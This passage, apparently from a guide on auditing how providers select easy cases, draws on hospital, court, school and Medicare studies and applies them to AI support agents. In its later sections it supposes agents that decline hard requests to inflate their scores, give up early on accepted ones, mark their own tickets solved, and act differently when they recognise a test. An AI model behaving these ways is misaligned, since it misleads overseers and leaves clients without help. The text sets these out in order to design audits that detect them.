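The patients in the study were all very ill emergency cases, and 37% died within a year. The finding therefore provides little evidence about planned surgery, where selection is easier.

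### Estimating each hospital's quality

Measuring one hospital is harder than showing that scores are right on average, because few patients reach any given hospital as a result of which ambulance happened to pick them up. *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data* (Hull, 2018) therefore combines two estimates for each hospital: a noisy one from ambulance assignment, which is free of patient selection, and a precise one from ordinary risk adjustment, which may be biased.

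A simplified version weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error. Suppose a hospital's estimated death rate is 14% from the ambulance data, with a typical error of 4 points, and 9% from risk adjustment, with a typical error, including bias, of 2 points. The weights are 1/16 and 1/4, so the ambulance estimate gets one-fifth of the total weight and the combined estimate is 10%.

Hull found that using the ambulance data hardly changed which types of hospital would gain from performance payments, although it increased the amounts. In most markets, patients tended to go to hospitals that suited them. A single ranking is therefore a poor guide for an individual patient, because the hospital that is best on average may not be best for her.

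Hospital closures provide another test because they force patients to go elsewhere. In *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?*, Chandra, Dalton and Staiger (2023) checked whether outcomes improved as much as the scores predicted when a poorly rated hospital closed, and worsened as much when a well-rated one did. According to Dalton's online summary, risk-adjusted scores overstated the effects on deaths and readmissions by about 10%, and those on costs and length of stay by around 40%. Scores without risk adjustment were further off. The ambulance and closure studies both suggest that adjusted death and readmission scores mostly reflect real differences between hospitals.

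### Hip and knee replacements in England

The conclusion was different for planned surgery in England, where the National Health Service (NHS) pays private hospitals for some operations. Anderson, Friebel and colleagues (2024), in *Patient outcomes, efficiency, and adverse events for elective hip and knee replacement*, compared 169,232 NHS-funded patients in private hospitals with 362,659 in NHS hospitals. Private hospitals usually have no critical care unit and may decline patients who might need one. A doctor can judge that risk in person, but the database records only age, sex, deprivation and a list of illnesses.

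The instrument was how much closer a patient lived to the nearest private hospital than to the nearest NHS one. Each extra kilometre of this difference raised the chance of treatment at the private hospital by 0.7 percentage points. The table gives the difference in risk at private hospitals, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Unadjusted | Adjusted for recorded features | With the instrument (95% confidence interval) |
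|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |
| Emergency readmission within 28 days | −2.30 | −1.81 | −0.60 (−1.90 to 0.70) |
| Transfer to another hospital | −0.90 | −0.76 | +0.46 (−0.76 to 1.69) |
| Pressure ulcer | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) |
| Infection linked to the hospital | −1.26 | −1.15 | −0.57 (−0.81 to −0.32) |
| Stay of more than two days after surgery | −13.3 | −11.7 | +26.5 (18.3 to 34.7) |

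Most of the private hospitals' advantage was no longer statistically significant, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that ordinary adjustment had missed important differences between the patients. Their conclusion is plausible, but the result does not establish that the two kinds of hospital are equally good, because the interval for readmissions still includes the adjusted estimate of −1.81.

The difference in infections remained significant, but it may reflect how hospitals recorded them. NHS hospitals recorded infections about 17 times as often as private ones. An instrument can make the patients comparable, but it can't correct for differences in how hospitals record outcomes. An AI agent that marks its own tickets as solved would raise the same problem.

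A Hausman test compares the ordinary estimate with the instrument's, and a significant difference suggests hidden selection. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, the difference was not significant for deaths or pressure ulcers (p = 0.17 and 0.32), which is usually read to mean that the test did not detect hidden selection. It had little chance of doing so because both outcomes were rare, with fewer than eight deaths in private hospitals. Anderson and colleagues instead report that the two outcomes failed the test, and they take this as a sign that the instrument's estimates are biased.

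A more worrying failure came when Anderson and colleagues used the distances to the nearest private hospital and the nearest NHS hospital as separate instruments. If both are valid, they should give similar estimates, and a Sargan–Hansen test checks whether they do. The test rejected this version for every outcome, and the researchers set it aside. But their main instrument is the difference between the same two distances. The rejection could mean that the effect of private care varies between patients, or that where patients live affects their outcomes other than through the choice of hospital. In the second case, the main estimates would be unreliable too.

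Two further results add to the doubt. In the raw figures, private patients were less likely to stay more than two days, but when estimated using the instrument, their risk was 26.5 points higher, a surprisingly large reversal. The estimate for readmissions also changed from −0.60 to +1.17 points when the researchers added patients' own ratings of their joints before surgery, which were available for fewer patients.

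Distance is a weaker instrument than ambulance dispatch in that people who live near a private hospital may be richer or healthier than others, since hospitals choose where to build and people choose where to live. The ambulance studies avoid much of this problem by comparing people in the same postal code.

### Outcomes known only for accepted cases

An instrument can also help when declined cases have no outcome at all, a problem researchers call selective labels. The standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant in jail cannot fail to appear for trial, so the records can't show what he would have done if released. Similarly, when an AI agent declines a request, the records can't show how the agent would have done on it.

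Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues, used these differences in leniency to compare algorithms with judges, a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. The researcher uses an algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and removes the riskiest 10. If the remaining 80 include fewer people who miss their trial or reoffend than the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better at the same release rate. The method can only simulate decisions stricter than the lenient judge's, because there are no outcomes for the 10 people whom that judge detained.

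Leniency can also show how an AI agent would do on requests it declines. Suppose a company sends requests at random to two copies of the same support agent, which differ only in how readily they decline. Out of 1,000 requests each, the cautious copy attempts the 600 easy ones and solves 570. The bolder copy attempts 760 and solves 694, as in the earlier example. Both received similar requests, so the success rate on those that only the bolder copy attempts is:

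(694 − 570) / (760 − 600) = 124 / 160 = 77.5%

This is far below the cautious copy's headline score of 95%. The auditor does not need to know which requests were hard, or even which ones the cautious copy would have declined.

We have to guess how the agent would do if it attempted more requests than the bolder copy. If the other 240 requests also had a 77.5% chance of success, the agent would solve 88.0% of all requests by attempting everything. The true figure in the example is 85.0%, because the remaining requests are harder. Adding a third copy that attempted even more requests would improve the guess by showing that the success rate falls.

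The calculation fails if the copies differ in skill as well as caution. A judge who is good at spotting risk can release more people and still see fewer of them reoffend. Similarly, an agent that is better at recognising the requests it can solve can attempt more requests and still fail at fewer of them.

Comparing decision-makers' leniency does not help with cases that everyone declines. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that these corrections give more weight to accepted cases that resemble the declined ones, and there may be none. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement to infer the missing outcomes. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled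 Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes it, if experts consistently reject a type of case, the researcher assumes it would have turned out badly. This may be reasonable for experienced doctors, but it would be circular in an audit of easy-input selection because it assumes that the provider was right to decline.

When decision-makers know things that the records omit, the data may support only a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges, and gets exact answers only by assuming that selection does not depend on unrecorded features.

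Case selection can still affect evaluation after a system is retrained. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a system that scores every case, but outcomes are observed only for cases that score above its threshold. If the developer evaluates the next version only on those cases, its results will also depend on which cases the earlier version selected.

### Possible instruments for AI agents

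The sources of variation below are proposals, and the hospital and court studies did not test them on AI agents. An outage illustrates what we could learn by using one of them as an instrument.

Suppose that when a support agent is working, it attempts 760 of every 1,000 requests and solves 694, while human staff take the other 240 and solve 190. The agent's success rate is 91.3% and the staff's is 79.2%, so the agent looks 12 points better. During outages staff handle everything, and they solve 900 of 1,000. With the agent working, the two together solve only 884. The agent's effect on the requests it attempts is therefore:

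(88.4% − 90.0%) / 76% = −2.1 percentage points

Staff would have done slightly better than the agent on the same requests. They looked worse only because they got the ones it declined.

With 1,000 requests in each period, the margin of error is about 3.6 points either way. That rules out a 12-point advantage for the agent but doesn't show that staff are better. The margin also depends on how often the instrument changes who handles a request. If it did so for only 10% of requests instead of 76%, the margin would be about 27 points, too wide to rule out a 12-point advantage.

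Outages may break the second and third conditions. Heavy traffic can cause an outage, and the requests that arrive then may be unusually hard. Staff who suddenly have to handle everything may also work worse than usual, which would make the agent look better by comparison. Short failures at an outside supplier are the most useful, especially at quiet times. The auditor should group requests by when the client first sent them, because some clients will wait and try again. Outages easily meet the one-direction condition, since they never cause a request to go to the agent.

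Load balancing spreads incoming requests over several machines. It is an instrument only if the machines run different agents, because otherwise it does not change which agent handles a request. Strict rotation or a random draw makes the requests comparable across agents. Many balancers pick the least busy machine, so an agent stuck on hard requests receives fewer new ones. Others keep sending a returning client to the same agent, so an agent that often fails accumulates clients with unsolved problems. The auditor can avoid this accumulation by using each client's first assignment.

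If a company sends requests to staff when someone is free and to the agent when nobody is, two clients who write a minute apart may get different treatment by luck, much as a neighbouring ambulance comes when the usual one is busy. But a long queue often means that something has broken and many clients have the same difficult problem, so the auditor should compare only requests that arrived close together. Waiting can also worsen clients' outcomes, whoever handles them, if they lose patience. If staff pick requests out of the queue, the assignment is no longer independent of difficulty.

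Companies often release a new version of an agent to some clients before others. If the company chooses the first group at random, the groups are comparable. If clients volunteer, the first group may be more skilled or have different problems. Other changes released at the same time, such as a better help page, could also affect the results. The one-direction condition is doubtful because the new version may attempt some requests that the old one declined and decline others that the old one attempted. The auditor can still compare the success rate over all requests between clients assigned the new version and clients assigned the old one. This measures the effect of the release as a whole, but not how well either version does on the requests it attempts.

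| Source of variation | Cases that the estimate covers |
|---|---|
| Outage | Requests that the agent attempts when it is working |
| Random load balancing between two agents | All requests that the balancer distributes, if the auditor counts every request assigned to each agent |
| Queue position | Requests that go to the agent only because staff are busy |
| Staggered release | All requests from clients in the random draw, for the release as a whole |

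Before relying on any of these assignments, the auditor should compare the recorded difficulty of requests in each group, as Doyle and colleagues did with predicted mortality. A clear difference means the assignment was related to difficulty. A close match is reassuring, but the groups may still differ in ways the records don't capture.

A simpler option for a company that controls its own routing is to assign a small share of requests at random and count each one in the results of the agent first assigned to it, even if that agent declines it or hands it on.

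## Planted cases and simulated clients

An auditor who can't control which real cases reach a provider can send it invented ones. In an audit study, the auditor writes cases that match in every respect but one, presents them as coming from ordinary clients, and records which ones the provider accepts. The auditor either picks at random which version each provider gets or sends every provider both. If acceptance differs by more than chance would produce, the cause is the feature the auditor varied.

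This design separates the provider's decision from the choices of clients and referrers. An invented patient doesn't pick the nearest hospital or stay away because a cardiologist expects the surgeon to refuse. The auditor also wrote the case, and so knows everything about it that the provider can know.

### Calls to specialist clinics

Bisgaier and Rhodes (2011), in *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance*, tested 273 specialist clinics in Cook County, Illinois. Research assistants posed as mothers who wanted an appointment for a sick child. The same person called each clinic twice, a month apart, with the same script. The child had private insurance in one call and public insurance for low-income families in the other. The conditions, such as a possible broken forearm in a 12-year-old, needed prompt attention.

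Rhodes and Bisgaier (2011), in *Limitations in Access to Dental and Medical Specialty Care*, report that clinics refused 66% of the callers with public insurance and 11% of those with private insurance. They also report how each clinic treated its pair of calls. The last cell below follows from the totals.

| | Accepted the child with public insurance | Refused the child with public insurance |
|---|---|---|
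| Accepted the child with private insurance | 89 | 155 |
| Refused the child with private insurance | 5 | 24 |

The evidence of a preference in which child to accept comes from the 160 clinics that accepted only one of the two, not from the 89 that accepted both or the 24 that refused both. If insurance made no difference, the 160 would have split about evenly. Instead, 155 accepted only the privately insured child and 5 accepted only the publicly insured one. Even the 89 clinics that accepted both made the publicly insured child wait 42 days on average, compared with 20 for the privately insured child.

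The callers' children were equally ill, so these clinics were not avoiding difficult cases. The more likely motive was money, since public insurance paid about $100 for an office visit of moderate severity and a commercial plan paid about $160. A companion study of dentists supports this explanation. Callers asked 85 practices to see a 10-year-old with a painful broken front tooth. The 44 practices outside the public programme refused 93.2% of the publicly insured callers, but when those callers offered to pay cash, 88.6% got an appointment. To detect easy-input selection, an auditor has to vary the difficulty of the case and keep the payment the same.

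An audit also measures something different from clients' overall access. In a national survey that Rhodes and Bisgaier cite, 24% of families with public insurance reported problems seeing a specialist their child needed, compared with 18% of those with private insurance. That 6-point gap is far smaller than the audit's 55-point gap. The survey covered the whole country, and a real family can try another clinic after a refusal.

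### Emails to schools

In *Education for All?*, Bergman and McFarlin (2020) wrote to 6,452 American schools that accept applications from outside their neighbourhood, varying how hard the child would be to teach. Many of the schools were charter schools, which are publicly funded but more independent than traditional public schools. A charter school with federal funding must hold a lottery if it has too many applicants, so it cannot openly choose the children who are easiest to teach. It can still discourage some parents from applying. Comparing lottery winners with losers gives a fair estimate of a school's effect on its applicants, but it doesn't show who never applied.

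The emails came from fictitious parents, who asked whether anyone could apply and how. The basic version did not mention the child's record. Other versions added one sentence, chosen at random, about the child's needs, behaviour or grades. In late 2014 the researchers wrote only to charter schools. In early 2018 they wrote to 2,169 pairs of schools, each a charter school and a nearby traditional public school, and sent both schools in a pair identical messages. Each school received two different versions per round, three to four weeks apart. The two rounds produced 14,806 observations.

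The first row below gives the share of basic emails that received a reply, and the other rows give changes from that share in percentage points.

| Sentence about the child | All schools | Charter schools | Traditional public schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% |
| Needs a separate classroom because of a disability | −5.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Behaves badly | −7.0 | −7.6 | −5.3 |
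| Has poor grades | −2.4 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| Has good grades and attendance | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.3 |

The last row is a check on the method. Schools answered the good-grades email as often as the basic one, so adding a sentence does not by itself put schools off.

The finding on poor grades is the least secure. The change was +0.4 points in the first round and −4.4 in the second. Bergman and McFarlin describe the results of the two rounds as the same, which is true for disability and behaviour but not for poor grades. The combined result for poor grades is also no longer significant at the 5% level after correction for testing several messages.

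A reply is also only a weak sign that a school would accept the child, so trained readers judged whether each reply encouraged the parent to apply. The researchers counted unanswered emails as not encouraging, which kept every email in the denominator. At traditional public schools, emails that mentioned bad behaviour got about a tenth fewer replies but about two-fifths fewer encouraging replies, which fell from 19.5% to 11.2% of emails. An auditor who counted only replies would have missed most of this difference.

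Cost seems to explain part of the pattern. Where states fund special education by formula, charter schools were 8.0 percentage points less likely to answer the disability email than the basic one. Where states reimburse some of the actual cost, the gap was about 1.2 points. Bergman and McFarlin call this evidence suggestive because funding rules were not randomly assigned. They also can't say how many children the missing replies kept out of a school.

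### Standardised patients

Calls and emails test whether a provider will take a case, but a provider can accept a hard case and then put little work into it. Health researchers study what happens after acceptance by using standardised patients, people they train to present the same condition to many doctors. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, explain that the researchers know the correct diagnosis because they designed the case, whereas ordinary records show only what the doctor thought was wrong. Every doctor also sees the same case, so there is no case mix to adjust for.

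The researchers score effort, the share of necessary questions and examinations the doctor completes, separately from correctness, which depends on the treatment. A doctor can do well on one and poorly on the other, or be correct in some respects but not others. In Indian studies of tuberculosis, many doctors who ordered the right test also prescribed unnecessary antibiotics. Kwan and colleagues recommend reporting each component, because changing the weights in an overall index can change how doctors rank.

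A study in rural India sent the same standardised patients to doctors who worked in both a public and a private clinic. The doctors were more likely to treat the case correctly in their private clinics. Their scores on the checklist of questions and examinations were among the best in the sample there, but among the worst in their public clinics. With real patients, researchers could have attributed the gap to case mix.

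Researchers can also compare what doctors know with what they do. After the disguised patient's visit, a survey team openly presents the same case and asks the doctor how to handle it. Doctors in China and India did much better when they knew it was a test, so ignorance doesn't explain their poor performance with the disguised patient.

Standardised patients cannot fake a visible injury, and researchers have not yet validated the method for repeat visits to the same doctor. Standardised patients also describe their symptoms more clearly than many real patients do, which may make doctors look better than they are.

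### False threats in airport baggage

Airports use planted cases continuously. At many of them, X-ray software projects stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto the images of some real bags, typically 1% to 4%, and records whether the security officer notices. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows officers threats more often, gives them regular feedback and measures their performance on the job.

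These purposes can conflict. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people missed more targets when only 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Rarity makes people less inclined to report a target, so they also raise fewer false alarms. Planting more threats may therefore make officers more alert and raise the measured detection rate above what it would be without the programme.

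Like hospital scores, an individual officer's score depends partly on which cases the officer gets. An officer who happens to get knives edge-on in crowded suitcases will miss more than one who gets easier images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results per officer, using a large and representative set of threats, and accounting for viewing angle, overlapping objects and the complexity of the bag.

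### How many cases an audit needs

The number of planted cases depends mostly on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of cases in each arm, meaning the number of easy cases and, separately, of hard ones.
- p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates for easy and hard cases.
- 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%.
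- 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is called 80% power.

If a provider accepts 90% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, the sum in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and n is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196.

| Acceptance of easy cases | Acceptance of hard cases | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 80% | 196 |
| 90% | 85% | 683 |
| 53% | 48% | 1,566 |

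The last row shows why Bergman and McFarlin needed thousands of emails to detect gaps of about 5 points.

Sending both versions to the same provider can reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose that in 12% of pairs the provider accepts only the easy case and in 2% only the hard one. The difference is still 10 points, but about 108 pairs (216 cases) are enough, instead of 392 cases. Fewer are needed because the two cases in a pair often share a reason for refusal, such as a clinic with no free appointments. Without shared reasons, pairing reduces the number by almost nothing.

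Reusing a few templates increases the number of cases an auditor needs. If the auditor writes seven variants of each request, and results for variants of the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2, from 196 cases per arm to about 431. Writing new requests is usually better than rewording old ones.

### Planting requests for an AI agent

The auditor can begin with a random sample of past requests from the company's log, including ones the agent declined, and remove personal details. Real requests contain the spelling mistakes, missing order numbers and confused explanations that invented ones tend to lack. For each request, the auditor writes an easier or harder version with the same topic, tone and approximate length. For example, one client might want to cancel a subscription, while the other wants to cancel one of two subscriptions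 on the same card and get a refund of the unused part of the fee.

Changing only the difficulty of a request is harder than changing only the name of an insurer. Staff who have not seen the agent's responses should confirm that the second request is harder and that both are within the agent's declared scope. A third version with an irrelevant extra sentence would serve the same purpose as the good-grades email.

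If the conversation takes several turns, another language model can play the client. This simulated client may be unrealistically patient and clear. The auditor can reduce this problem by basing the role on a real conversation, including the facts the client got wrong or mentioned late.

The auditor should give the agent the task itself rather than ask whether it could do it. *Secret shopper studies* (Rankin, Mosier-Mills and colleagues, 2022) cites an audit in which orthopaedic surgeons' offices gave different answers about public insurance to a faxed survey and to a simulated patient who tried to book. It also recommends leaving at least two weeks between calls to the same practice. If the agent remembers clients, the auditor should use a separate account for each request.

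Planting at a realistic rate takes time. If planted requests make up 2% of the traffic and the company receives 1,000 requests a month, the auditor can plant only 20 a month and needs almost 20 months to reach 392 planted requests. With 10,000 requests a month, two months are enough. A higher rate may be harmless if the agent handles each request separately. It is riskier if the agent keeps a memory across requests, or if the vendor watches the traffic and could notice.

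The auditor should record acceptance, effort and correctness in separate columns, and define the kinds of non-attempt the same way as for refusals and hand-offs. Suppose the auditor plants 200 pairs and gets the following results.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 180 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| Necessary steps carried out, on accepted requests | 95% | 55% |
| Solved | 171 | 80 |

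Acceptance alone suggests that the agent treats both kinds alike. The second row suggests that it gives up early on hard requests, for instance by checking only one of the two subscriptions. Hard requests need more steps, so counting all steps would be misleading. The auditor should instead list the necessary steps in advance.

The agent may be unable to carry out the missing steps. To find out, the auditor can adapt the open test used with doctors by giving the agent the same hard requests again, with an explicit instruction to complete every step. If it then solves 140 instead of 80, lack of ability does not explain most of the shortfall.

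The planted requests must not move real money or change real records. The company can create test accounts and have its payment and email systems return normal responses without carrying out the requested actions. It must also exclude planted requests from the agent's published score and training data. An outside auditor without access to these systems should send only requests that change nothing, such as questions about a refund policy.

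### When the agent recognises a test

Doctors sometimes suspect that a patient is simulated. In a study in Senegal, *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, researchers phoned the providers about eight weeks after the visits, and 17 said they had been suspicious, in 8.6% of consultations. The study compared two versions of the patient; eight of the suspicions were about one version and nine were about the other.

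AI models also sometimes recognise tests, and may then behave differently than they do with real clients. Suppose an agent accepts 90% of easy requests and 80% of hard ones, but accepts every request it recognises as planted. If it recognises 8.6% of the planted requests of each kind, the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.1, which hardly matters. If it recognises half of them, the gap shrinks to 5 points, and the auditor needs 432 requests per arm instead of 196.

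In this example, recognition can hide selection but cannot make it appear where there is none, so a gap would still be good evidence of selection, while finding no gap would be inconclusive. This would not hold if the agent recognised one version more often than the other. For example, hard requests may look more artificial, and an agent that declines anything suspicious would then seem to be declining them because they are hard.

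If the auditor has an estimate of the recognition rate, r, but does not know how recognition changes behaviour, the acceptance rate for unrecognised requests is still within a range:

(observed rate − r) / (1 − r) to observed rate / (1 − r)

With an observed rate of 80% and 8.6% recognition, the range is 78% to 88%. With 50% recognition, the lower limit falls to 60% and the formula's upper limit exceeds 100%, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent treats ordinary clients.

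The auditor can check whether the planted requests look real by asking reviewers to sort a mixture of planted and real ones. If the reviewers do better than chance, the planted requests need more work, but even if they don't, the agent may notice something they missed. Results from past real requests provide a second check, because a gap that appears in planted requests should also appear in the coverage figures for real ones.

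### Consent, cost and displaced clients

Asking permission for each test case would reveal the test. Collins, Moles and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales*, describe several alternatives. An employer or professional body can consent on behalf of its staff or members, or an ethics committee can waive consent. Each step away from individual consent saves effort but gives the people under study less control.

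For the study in *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, two ethics committees waived the requirement for doctors' consent. The researchers had argued that asking for consent would threaten the validity of the results and make the standardised patients more likely to be detected, and that the risk to both doctors and patients was minimal. In the Senegalese study, researchers obtained written consent instead. They told providers that visits would take place within six to eight months, but not which illness the patient would present. About a third of the providers were absent when the researchers sought consent, and gave permission to use their data afterwards.

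The Senegalese arrangement suits a company that buys an AI agent. The contract can allow planted requests throughout the year without giving dates or topics. Human staff who receive hand-offs should get the same general notice, since the audit will record their work too. Collins and colleagues also advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will report, and to whom, if they find unsafe practice. An agent's unsafe practice might be a false statement to a client about a medicine.

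Even a legitimate audit can fail if the people being studied see it as spying. The US Department of Health and Human Services planned to have callers pose as patients to measure access to primary care. According to Penn Medicine, the survey would have covered more than 4,000 doctors in nine states, but the department put it on hold within days of announcing it, after doctors objected. Rhodes and Miller (2012) examined the ethics of the method after the controversy, in *Simulated Patient Studies*. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* summarises their analysis as saying that deception can be justifiable if the researchers protect confidentiality, the risks are minimal and the knowledge is potentially valuable.

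Most of the cost comes from preparation. McFarlin told The Alligator, a student newspaper, that the school study took four years and cost about $125,000, or roughly $8 per email. Kwan and colleagues also find that training standardised patients is expensive but each additional visit is cheap. The costs of an AI audit should follow the same pattern, since writing and checking realistic pairs takes skilled work and sending them costs little.

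Planted cases can also take time from real clients. Bisgaier and Rhodes' dental callers cancelled every appointment after the call, and Rankin and colleagues advise keeping calls short. For an AI agent, the main burden falls on the staff who receive its hand-offs. If the agent declines 10% of 196 easy planted requests and 20% of 196 hard ones, and hands over every request it declines, staff would receive about 59. At 15 minutes each, that is about 15 hours of work. The company can avoid most of it by recording each hand-off and withdrawing the request before anyone starts on it, unless the audit also needs to measure how well staff handle declined cases.

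## Selection on features the auditor cannot see

Planted cases reveal selection only on features that the auditor chose to vary. If the provider selects on a hidden feature, its score can be too high even after adjustment for difficulty.

### A hidden split among the medium requests

The support agent in the earlier example solves 95% of 600 easy requests, 80% of 300 medium ones and 40% of 100 hard ones. Suppose half of the medium requests include a correct order number in the client's first message, and the agent solves 95% of these but only 65% of the rest. The agent processes the whole message, but the auditor's file records only whether a request is easy, medium or hard.

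Now suppose the agent attempts every easy and hard request but only the medium ones with a correct order number.

| Measure | Attempts everything | Declines the worse half of the medium requests |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 85% |
| Success among attempted | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Directly standardised rate | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| Success over eligible | 85.0% | 75.3% |

The agent would still solve 85.0% if it attempted everything. Standardisation makes the error worse here, because it applies the 95% success rate on the attempted medium requests to the whole class. More data would not correct the error. Coverage by class would also give little warning, since the agent attempts every hard request.

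For one class of requests, the error in the standardised rate is:

error = w × (1 − c) × (s₁ − s₀)

- w is the class's share of eligible requests.
- c is the agent's coverage of the class.
- s₁ is its success rate on the requests it attempts in the class.
- s₀ is the rate it would have on the ones it declines.

Here the error is 0.3 × 0.5 × 30 = 4.5 percentage points. The auditor knows everything in the formula except s₀.

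### How Medicare changed what insurers select on

Medicare Advantage lets people on Medicare get their benefits from a private insurer. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer gains if the member's care costs less than that. The insurer must accept everyone who applies, but its advertising, benefits and choice of doctors affect who applies.

Until 2000, Medicare's payment to insurers depended mainly on age, sex and similar facts, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's medical spending. In 2004 Medicare began to phase in a risk score based on some 70 groups of diseases, which explained 11%. In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues show how insurers might respond, using an example with three equally common types of people. It costs the insurer 1 per person to recruit healthy people and 2 to recruit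 a particular type of cancer patient.

| Type | Medical cost | Payment before | Profit before | Payment after | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Cancer, in chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | −7 | 9.5 | −5.5 |

Before the reform, the insurer recruits healthy people and Medicare overpays 3 for each of them. Afterwards it recruits cancer patients in remission, and Medicare overpays 3.5 for each. If the two cancer costs were 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment would fall to 2.5. Whether better adjustment saves money therefore depends on how much costs vary among people with the same recorded condition.

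Costs vary most among sick people. Medicare could overpay by at most $3,500 for someone with a risk score of 0.5, where 1 is average. An insurer that avoided the costliest tenth of people with a score of 5 would gain an average of over $9,000 on each of the others.

Similarly, an agent that could identify which requests it would solve could raise its success rate by 5 points in the easy class, 20 in the medium class and 60 in the hard class. When a score adjusts for hard requests, the agent gains most by attempting the easiest requests labelled "hard".

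### What the reform did to selection

Brown and colleagues tested this with a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare enrollees a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to medical claims. Private insurers did not report their members' costs, so the researchers took people's spending in traditional Medicare and compared those who switched to a private plan the next year with those who stayed. They observed more than 1,500 switches.

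| Switchers compared with stayers | Before 2004 | Change from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $2,847 lower | $173 lower, not significant |
| Risk score | 0.305 lower | 0.106 higher |
| Spending, given the risk score | About the same | Over $1,200 lower |

After the reform, new members had higher risk scores than earlier switchers, but they still cost less than stayers by about the same amount as before. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that overpayments fell overall.

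*How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (Newhouse, Price and colleagues, 2014) repeated the main comparison with 20% of all Medicare claims from 2001 to 2011. The survey had only about 150 to 600 switchers a year, too few to study the transition year by year. The paper left out disabled people, people in institutions and those also on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

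| Years | Features held equal | Switchers' spending compared with stayers' |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Age and sex | $1,964 lower |
| 2001–02 | Risk score | $284 lower |
| 2006–10 | Risk score | $320 lower |

The relevant comparison is between the first and last rows, because each controls for roughly the factors Medicare used to set payments at the time. From the first to the last, the selection insurers could profit from fell by more than four-fifths.

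Newhouse and colleagues also found that selection at a given risk score increased between 2003 and 2005, which agrees with the earlier result. They doubt that insurers intended it, because the old formula still determined much of the payment and even a relatively cheap patient with a costly disease could lose them money. The two studies differ mainly over what the increase meant and whether it lasted. Brown and colleagues' data end before the new formula took full effect.

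The larger sample makes Newhouse and colleagues' account of the later years more convincing, but the new formula may not explain all of the improvement. Medicare also restricted when members could leave a plan, starting in 2006, and raised its payments. By 2007 to 2009, insurers would have received 13% to 14% more than traditional Medicare's costs even without selection. Insurers have less reason to select members when nearly all of them are profitable. Newhouse discloses that he is a director of Aetna, which sells these plans.

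*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that hidden selection will add about 11%, or $57 billion, to Medicare Advantage payments in 2026. That is roughly $1,600 per member at 2025 enrolment. MedPAC counts as selection any tendency of members to cost less than their risk scores predict, before the plan has managed their care. This can happen because some people use little care whatever their health, or because some plans' benefits appeal less to people who are costly for their score. MedPAC says it is often impossible to separate the causes.

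Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, object that such estimates rely on switchers, who make up only about a third of members. They work for the insurer Humana, but the objection is reasonable. Newhouse and colleagues report that in 1998, people who had been in a private plan for less than a year had a death rate 21% lower than similar people in traditional Medicare. For members of five years or more, the difference was 11%. Selection measured when people join can therefore overstate the difference across all members.

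### Whether acceptance predicts the outcome

Economists have tests for whether one party to a contract knows something missing from the other's records. Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, proposed a simple test of whether drivers know their own risks better than the insurer does. If they do, those who buy more cover should have more accidents than others whom the insurer treats as identical.

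For an audit, the same idea takes two equations:

attempted = f(recorded features) + u

solved = g(recorded features) + v

The auditor estimates both and checks whether u and v are correlated. A positive correlation means the provider tends to attempt cases that turn out better than the records predict.

The test needs outcomes from the same source for both attempted and declined cases. Suppose the auditor draws 100 attempted and 100 declined medium requests at random, and staff work through copies of all 200 without knowing which the agent attempted. If they solve 92 of the attempted requests and 74 of the declined ones, the difference is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 10. The attempted requests were easier in some way that the label "medium" does not capture.

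Using the same staff for both groups avoids a problem with the insurance version, where people with more cover may have more accidents because they take less care. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by using spending from before the switch, which the new insurer could not have affected.

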